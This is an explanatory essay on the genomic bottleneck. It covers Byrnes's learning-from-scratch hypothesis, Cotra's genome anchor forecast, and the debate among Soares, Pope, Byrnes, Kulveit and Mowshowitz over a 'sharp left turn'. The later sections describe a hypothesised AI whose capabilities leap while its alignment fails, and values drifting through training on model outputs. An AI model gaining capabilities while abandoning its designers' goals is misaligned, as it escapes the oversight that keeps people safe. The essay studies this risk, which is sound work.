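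Byrnes's most specific evidence comes from the cerebellum's granule cells, which number about 50 billion, more than half of the brain's neurons. They are thought to mix incoming signals in many combinations, so that later cells can pick out the useful ones. Byrnes finds it hard to believe that a genome of less than a gigabyte determines exactly which input each granule cell receives. Even one bit per cell would take up 6.25 gigabytes, eight times the genome's capacity. If the choice among nearby inputs is random, as he thinks, then the meaning of any given signal is not fixed in advance, and the cells downstream have to learn it.

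A short rule could connect the cells either randomly or in a regular pattern, so evidence that the wiring is random has to come from anatomy, not from the size of the genome. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of cells that seem to perform the same kind of mixing, but Byrnes says he is not sure about vertebrates.

He is confident in the hypothesis mostly because he has used it for years to explain findings in neuroscience and psychology without reaching a dead end. That should persuade other people less, since people can keep using a flexible enough theory to explain findings whether or not it is true.

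### Where Byrnes disagrees with Zador and Yudkowsky

Byrnes complains that Zador, in his 2019 paper, discusses learning and innateness as if the brain were uniform, and never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ radically. The complaint is persuasive because most of Zador's behavioural evidence does not distinguish between the two. A mouse that digs its species' burrow without having seen one might do so because of a circuit in its brainstem, or because of an inherited reward that makes a certain kind of digging satisfying.

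Zador and Byrnes agree that much behaviour has an innate basis and that the genome holds compact rules, but they disagree about whether those rules give the cortex useful skills before it has learned anything. Visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring. Zador took this as a hint that a small genome favours generic rules, while Byrnes thinks it suggests a general learning algorithm that starts with no skills.

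The experiments with artificial networks do not show which of them is right. Shuvaev and colleagues showed that a short description can generate a network that recognises digits before further training, but not that evolution did anything similar with the cortex. Midler and Vazquez's networks evolved to learn quickly without performing any better at birth, which is closer to what Byrnes has in mind.

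Yudkowsky's account of empathy as a simple circuit laid over older machinery fits easily with Byrnes's view, but his other main example doesn't. People do badly at a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, but much better when the same puzzle is about catching cheats. Yudkowsky accepts the usual explanation, that humans have built-in cheater detectors. If such a detector consists of ready-made circuits in the cortex, Byrnes's hypothesis rules it out. Byrnes could still allow an innate interest in cheating that makes people learn to reason about it especially well.

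### Pointing to a concept that does not exist yet

Learning from scratch creates a problem for any account of how evolution shaped human values. Natural selection would favour people who wanted many descendants, but each brain has to learn the idea of a descendant, and some people never learn it. The neurons that come to represent it may be in a different place in every brain, so a genome cannot contain an instruction to reward activity in those neurons. Byrnes thinks that programmers would face the same difficulty if they wanted a brain-like AI to care about curing Alzheimer's disease, because the concept would be somewhere inside a vast, unlabelled structure that the AI had learned.

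Humans nevertheless have strong feelings about abstract things. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, describes Byrnes's proposed solution in an essay for Asterisk. The Steering Subsystem has simple senses of its own, including a visual area that detects faces, motion and threats. Suppose it makes a child flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards her. Elsewhere in the brain, circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors learn to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex is representing. Neurons that predict the flinch well keep their influence, and the others lose it. Once the child has a concept of spiders, the neurons for it become part of the prediction, so hearing that a spider is on her back is enough to frighten her.

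For a fear of spiders, the genome only has to specify the flinch, a crude detector that triggers it, and a rule for learning to predict it. It doesn't have to specify which neurons will represent spiders. Byrnes suggests that shame, pride and laughter work similarly, and that the brain has hundreds or thousands of these learned predictors.

This would explain how a short genome can influence what people feel about things that did not exist when it evolved. It also implies that the influence is indirect, since a learned predictor can attach a feeling to the wrong things. Fruit flies provide some biological support. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the brain's centre for learning associations. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and says that testing it properly would require much better maps of the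 brain.

### Could evolution be a kind of pretraining?

People in AI often compare evolution to pretraining, and childhood to the shorter stage of training that follows. In a 2025 interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Marblestone how evolution could have done the pretraining when so little information passes through the genome. Patel gave the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which is four times too high, so the puzzle is harder than he suggested. Pretraining GPT-3 produced 175 billion weights, which fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 450 times the capacity of the human genome.

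Marblestone answers that evolution put little into the initial state of the cortex and much more into the signals that train it. Patel observed that a reward function might take a single line of Python, so a thousand of them would need hardly any space. Marblestone agreed, and added that predictors of the kind Byrnes describes would extend each reward to many situations that the genome does not specify.

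His evidence is that cells vary more outside the cortex. In the essay he cites a 2023 Nature study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A reflex that works without learning needs particular neurons to connect with each other, which they probably do by carrying distinctive molecules on their surfaces. A general learning algorithm can run on many copies of the same few cell types.

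Byrnes's theory predicts this finding, but the finding is not strong evidence for the claim about rewards. These regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, and might need many cell types for those functions. A count of cell types also does not measure information. When Patel asked how many bases the innate circuits require, Marblestone did not know.

If Marblestone is right, comparing evolution to pretraining is misleading, because pretraining produces a network that already has skills. Evolution would pass on something closer to the code for a training run: the learning algorithm, the starting architecture and the rewards. Byrnes goes further, saying that anyone who speaks of "evolutionary pretraining" is rejecting his hypothesis. Zador's point that an animal benefits from its ancestors' experience holds either way, since that experience could have shaped the rewards as easily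 as the wiring.

### From a short genome to a forecast

Byrnes also uses the size of the genome to argue that people could work out how to build a brain-like AI sooner than most neuroscientists expect, because a design that fits into less than a gigabyte can only be so complicated. He says this is not his strongest argument. He puts more weight on the fact that humans invented quantum mechanics, which resembled nothing in their ancestors' lives. He thinks an algorithm capable of that must rely on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and things are made of other things, rather than on a mass of special tricks. Even so, he declines to say whether scientists will understand the learning parts of the brain in five years or a hundred.

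A short design can still be very hard to find. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 32 bytes, yet no computer could find it by trying every possibility. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the human genome, testing each version by growing an animal from it. Engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can study a working brain. How much this helps depends on how easily they can recognise the important rules.

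Some critics object that a genome is useless without a cell to read it and a womb to grow in, so the design must be larger than the DNA. Byrnes replies that the genome specifies this machinery too. This is a good answer to how much inherited information evolution could have accumulated, although an embryo does start with a working cell from its mother. It is less convincing as a guide to how long a computer program would have to be, because the length of any description depends on what the reader already supplies. The genome can leave out the physics and chemistry of development, as Mitchell and Cheney noted. Programmers would have to simulate the parts of that process that matter or find substitutes for them. The substitutes might be short, since a learning rule need not include the chemistry that implements it, but the program's length can't be worked out from the number of bases alone.

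Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, turned genome size into an actual forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors. For the "genome anchor" she assumed that the model would have about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10⁸, though it would do as much computing as a network hundreds of thousands of times larger. It would run at about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second of experience. Each data point would last between one and 32 years, to match the time evolution needs to test a genome, with a typical value of about five years (1.7 × 10⁸ seconds). With roughly one data point per parameter, the total is

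10¹⁶ × 1.7 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10³³ operations.

Cotra gave this anchor only about 10% of the weight in her forecast, and she had good reasons to doubt it. No one knew of an architecture that did so much with so few parameters, and gradient descent might not be able to search the space of genome-like programs. She also calculated that if the assumption were correct, a model about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain that could pick up new video games quickly should have cost only about $2.25 million to train, but nobody had produced one. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess at how much long-term experience an ordinary network would need.

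The choice of 7.5 × 10⁸ is hard to defend. Cotra counted the whole genome, but noted that a more careful estimate would account for what fraction matters for the brain. Using Yudkowsky's fraction would cut the parameter count a hundredfold. Mice have almost exactly as much DNA as humans, so the method gives both species nearly the same number of parameters. Alexander (2022) added in *Biological Anchors* that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours.

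Cotra's overall forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, which now looks much too late. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, while she had expected an improvement of about 30%. Together with growth in hardware and spending, this multiplied effective computing power by 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. The choice of anchors mattered little, since dropping all of them except the human brain with tasks lasting hours to days hardly changes the result. The genome anchor has therefore never had a real test. Progress since 2020 has come from training ever larger networks with ordinary architectures rather than from finding a compact program that grows into a large one.

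## Whether human evolution predicts a sudden jump in AI capabilities

Cotra's forecast used biology to estimate when powerful AI will arrive. Another argument from biology concerns how suddenly it will arrive. Evolution improved animal brains slowly for hundreds of millions of years, and then one species went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in about 100,000 years with much the same brain throughout. Some researchers expect AI systems to make a similar leap. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on why humans made theirs. One explanation is that humans found a way around the genomic bottleneck, though people in this debate don't all mean the same thing by that term.

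### Three obstacles with one name

In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that because of the genomic bottleneck, each person has to rediscover what their parents already knew about the world. He added that people would be much worse at unfamiliar tasks if the bottleneck had been less tight. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disagreed, and the discussion that followed turned up three separate obstacles:

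| Obstacle | Example | Would a longer genome help? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning is hard to get into the genome | An animal that learns where food grows cannot write this into its eggs or sperm | No |
| Knowledge is hard to get out of the genome into a child's brain | Genes can make a baby interested in people but cannot easily install the ability to add | Not by itself |
| Information is costly to keep in the genome | Selection has to remove harmful mutations from all the DNA that matters | Only if selection could maintain the extra DNA |

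Ngo replied that he meant all three together, which is much broader than what Zador meant. He also conceded that Wentworth was probably right to doubt that storage was the main problem.

Wentworth's reason was that most of the genome is junk, and evolution could have used some of that space if animals had gained by inheriting more information. One commenter answered that junk takes almost no selection to maintain because mutations in it do no harm, so its presence is little evidence of how hard useful DNA is to maintain. Wentworth granted this but thought that how useful a gene must be to survive its own mutations doesn't depend on how many other genes there are.

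Another commenter argued that the genes do compete, because they share a limited supply of selection. Suppose that an average parent has n children (counting each child as half) and that one of them survives to breed. Picking one child out of n provides log₂ n bits of correction per generation. If L is the number of functional bases, b the information in each and μ the chance that a base mutates, the genome can keep its information only if

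L × b × μ ≤ log₂ n.

With four children, two bits per base and a mutation rate of about 10⁻⁸, L can be at most 10⁸ bases, or 3% of the human genome. This figure is very rough, because the commenter admitted they had never studied evolutionary genetics, and selection can remove several mutations at once. But it is close to the lower estimates of how much of the genome is functional, so the capacity limit may be real and tighter than the genome's length suggests.

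Another of Wentworth's arguments bears on Zador's claim that the small genome favours general rules. Suppose a system has N adjustable parameters and a solution works as long as M of them have the right values. The other N − M can take any value, so a solution with a small M can occur in many more ways, and a blind local search is more likely to find it. If so, evolution would tend to find compact rules even in a genome with plenty of room.

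### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the term "sharp left turn" for a sudden, dangerous leap in AI capabilities. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicted that some AI would eventually generalise far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. At the same moment, its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its designers want, would prove shallow and fail.

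Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more copies of their genes. It never selected for rocket engineering, yet humans reached the Moon. Humans also didn't start caring about gene copies once they were clever enough to understand them, and they invented condoms. Soares explains the difference by saying that many kinds of training push a system towards the same accurate ways of thinking, while nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its designers had in mind.

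People often describe the claim about speed in terms of outer and inner loops. In humans, evolution was the outer loop, and the inner loop it produced gained abilities far faster than evolution had ever supplied them. Training an AI is also an outer loop, so it too might produce something inside the AI that improves much faster than training can improve it. Soares knew that some people credit the human leap to culture and think it can't be repeated in a world that already has culture, but he chose not to argue the point.

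### Pope's reply

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that human evolution is not evidence that AI capabilities will jump suddenly. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope attributes the leap in human capabilities to culture, which lets people pass on some of the learning that other animals lose at death.

To show how much difference this makes, Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second for a generation of 20 years:

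2 × 20 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.2 billion updates.

Evolution makes one update per generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is passed on, culture still gains the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation, so it changes roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

The rate of two updates a second hardly matters, since a tenfold error would still leave culture far ahead. The assumption that one brain update is worth about as much as one round of natural selection matters more. Pope thinks brain updates are probably better, but he offers no common measure, and a round of selection acts on thousands of genes in a whole population. He also gives no evidence for the figure of one part in 10,000, which has to count only new knowledge added to the common stock. If parents teach their children only what their own parents taught them, they pass on plenty of learning, but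 the stock does not grow.

The last premise is that AI development has no comparable waste to remove. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the result, making one small change to the design and starting again. Pope cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which describes predicting some of the model's abilities from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. He admits that developers usually train each new model from scratch. But each one uses far more computation than the last, so saving the earlier work would gain them little. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing the computation from all earlier models would add only 11% (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on).

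Pope says AI would repeat the human leap for the same reasons only if a developer built an inner learner whose training objective left out human values, gave it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer loop, and left it unsupervised. He compares this to a car maker using landmines as hubcaps, and says other manufacturers have nothing to learn from the resulting explosions.

Pope never mentions Zador, and his argument depends on learning being lost at death, not on Zador's limit on genome capacity. Even a genome a thousand times as long would contain nothing a parent had learned, because animals cannot write what they learn into it. If they could, and each of Pope's 120,000 surviving updates per generation took up one bit, the human genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits would take 50,000 generations, or a million years, to fill. A short genome is therefore not in itself a reason to expect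 the leap Pope describes.

### Engineers in evolution's place

Byrnes had attacked the same comparison two years earlier on different grounds. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he argued that it wrongly matches evolution with training. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He prefers to match the genome with the code for a training run, and a lifetime's learning with the run itself. Evolution then corresponds to the engineers who write the code.

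He expects engineers to keep that place because learning algorithms are well suited to being designed by people. An automated search works best when a program is too complicated for people to write but quick enough to test millions of times, such as a program that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles, and testing one can take weeks on a large computer. If each test of a human-like learner took months, an automated search could run only a few dozen, and its programmers would look at the results and improve the design themselves.

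Byrnes was least sure about the case in which training produces a system that already knows a lot and can keep learning without further training. He thought the comparison with evolution might work there, but doubted anyone would build AGI that way. Today's language models are closer to this case than to the others he considered, since they start with vast knowledge and can work out new things during a conversation.

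Pope sees no reason to expect a leap like the human one, while Byrnes's version of the argument allows for one because engineers might discover a much better learning algorithm. Commenting on Pope's essay, Byrnes suggested viewing the whole industry as a slow outer loop around very powerful inner ones, in which companies launch many training runs and others copy whatever works best. Pope answered that the human leap had depended on usable optimisation power growing by five to nine orders of magnitude, and that no developer would suddenly get that much more computing power than its predecessors. Byrnes replied that a new algorithm could also make a training run much better than earlier ones. Pope agreed that such a jump was more likely, but said that human evolution was not evidence for it.

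### Why only humans?

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, thinks Pope has the biology wrong. Animals have many ways to pass things on without genes. Young ones imitate their parents, mothers influence their offspring through hormones and useful microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. About a tenth of the neurons in two areas of a monkey's cortex respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do it, which Kulveit takes as a sign that monkeys have ample capacity to imitate. If keeping what parents learned were such an easy way to gain capabilities, he argues, other species should have made a sudden jump too.

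Pope replied that these channels are saturated. They give each generation a fixed advantage over what its genes provide, whereas human culture keeps accumulating. Kulveit did not accept that the channels were saturated, and thought it more likely that the benefit of passing on more did not outweigh the burden on the animal.

A simple model shows how much can depend on a small difference here. Let K be a group's stock of learned knowledge. Each generation keeps a fraction r of it and adds a fixed amount a:

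K(next) = r × K + a.

When r is below 1, the stock levels off at a / (1 − r). A species that keeps 90% levels off at 10a, and one that keeps 99% at 100a. If nothing is lost, the stock grows without limit. Pope's description fits species on both sides of this threshold, but it does not explain how humans crossed it.

Kulveit's candidates include symbolic language, which he compares to a software upgrade that lets an old telephone line carry far more data. He also imagines a species with all the capacity it needs, lacking only one short, specific piece of information. In either case, progress could be abrupt without a large change in the brain. Pope responded that he had never meant to explain why humans were the exception. He held that the leap required the unused power of individual learning, along with other conditions. This claim is easier to defend, but it weakens his conclusion about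 AI, since AI might have a counterpart to one of those other conditions.

Kulveit also doubted that AI wastes so little of what it learns. A user could explain something new to GPT-4, but none of it would carry over to a fresh conversation. This resembles the loss of learning at death more closely than anything in Pope's account of training. The model's weights survive, but what it worked out during the conversation is lost unless someone saves and reuses it.

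### How much can one example show?

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objects to the inference that an event is uninformative because we know why it happened. He asks readers to imagine that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and that people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argues that anyone would find this reassuring about AI, so the opposite, which is what we observe, should be at least a little worrying.

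Pope replied that the human leap is not evidence that learning systems in general tend to make such leaps. If they do have that tendency, humans were almost certain to make one. But Pope thinks humans were almost certain to make one even if they don't, because what people learned was lost when they died until culture allowed it to be passed on. Since he considers the leap equally likely either way, he concludes that it should not change anyone's mind about learning systems in general. He regards Mowshowitz's alternative world as close to impossible.

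The reasoning is valid, but it depends heavily on "almost certain", and Kulveit's objections make it hard to be that sure. Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence in G and thinks humans would have had an 80% chance of making the leap without it. The human example should raise that credence to about 24%, or to 33% if they put the chance at only 50%. Calling the example "not much evidence" is therefore easier to defend than Pope's "no evidence".

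Mowshowitz also asked why the inner loop would need billions of times the power of the outer one, when being better at the relevant tasks might be enough. Pope replied that his list covered only leaps with the same cause as the human one, and that he had not tried to rule out leaps with other causes.

On alignment, Pope regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs on different data, because each person's brain learns from scratch. He therefore denies that modern humans are ancient humans behaving differently in new surroundings. Mowshowitz is not reassured, because AI developers also keep training new systems on new data.

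### Can AI keep what it learns?

Byrnes's main objection concerns what he calls autonomous learning. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, improved in a similar way. In 2023 Byrnes said that language models could not learn this way, and he thought progress might be very fast once someone made it work. Another commenter replied that such a jump would require the breakthrough to arrive all at once, and that if early versions worked only moderately well, developers would improve them gradually.

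Pope thinks autonomous learning works only where a system can tell its good outputs from its bad ones. The system then produces many attempts, keeps the best and trains on them. In chess, the rules always determine who won, and a program such as Lean can check a formal proof. In most other fields, the system's scores for its outputs eventually stop tracking real quality, and progress stalls.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes answered that people can judge whether an idea is coherent without such a checker, and that their judgement improves with practice. For example, human mathematicians built their subject without Lean. He thinks progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. In his view, Pope explains how humans pass ideas on but says too little about how they select and build on them.

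Byrnes also replaces evolution with an invented designer called Ev. She gives humans a learning algorithm and a set of drives, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds birth control, video games and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed. The story does not depend on a small genome or on what is lost when each animal dies, so Pope's reply does not apply to it. But it is a thought experiment, and its argument relies on Ev's long absence. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a later essay, concludes from it that danger depends on how closely someone supervises the learner. AI companies can check on their systems far more often than Ev did.

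Since Pope wrote his essay, developers have made heavy use of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. One commenter on the essay suggested that very long chains of thought meet Pope's three conditions for a human-style leap. Another pointed out that developers can train a model on the contents of its reasoning, while evolution has no access to what an animal has learned. The same commenter added that the model keeps its weights from one problem to the next, including whatever it has learned about human values. Both differences support Pope's argument, at least as long as developers read and use the reasoning.

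In January 2025, Byrnes noted that no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, and joked that this might already be out of date. By late 2026, AI systems had settled problems that had been open for decades, and computers had checked some of the proofs. Training against a reliable checker can evidently take a system well past the human examples it started from. This fits Pope's view of where autonomous learning works, but it also shows that a field can change very quickly once it does. It is less clear whether the same will happen in fields without a checker. Byrnes had heard that the early reasoning models got better at science problems and slightly worse at poetry.

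Training models on text written by other models is the closest thing in AI to culture, because it passes one model's discoveries on to the next. In 2023, Pope named it as one of two possible routes to a fast takeoff, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. He considered it the riskier route because models get their values mostly from their training data, and repeated rounds could make those values strange. He also expected models to need new experiments before they could get far in a new field. Byrnes disagrees about the need for new experiments, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, and much published data has never been properly analyzed.

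Pope's other route was AI that does AI research. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Pope thought this would speed up progress less abruptly than culture did for humans, and that researchers would have time to experiment along the way. Mowshowitz replied that if many fast copies of a human-level researcher went to work, the change could take a few years or even months, which he considers sharp enough. So far capabilities have risen quickly through a succession of models, and no single system has moved far ahead of all the others. This fits Pope's picture better than Soares's, but people still do part of the research, so the scenario Mowshowitz describes has not yet happened.

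A fast takeoff counts as a sharp left turn only if alignment also fails. Pope compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent capability advances and expected no serious conflicts, except with techniques that depend on a model's internal structure. Mowshowitz objected that all of these examples came from systems of roughly similar ability, while the worry is about far more capable systems.
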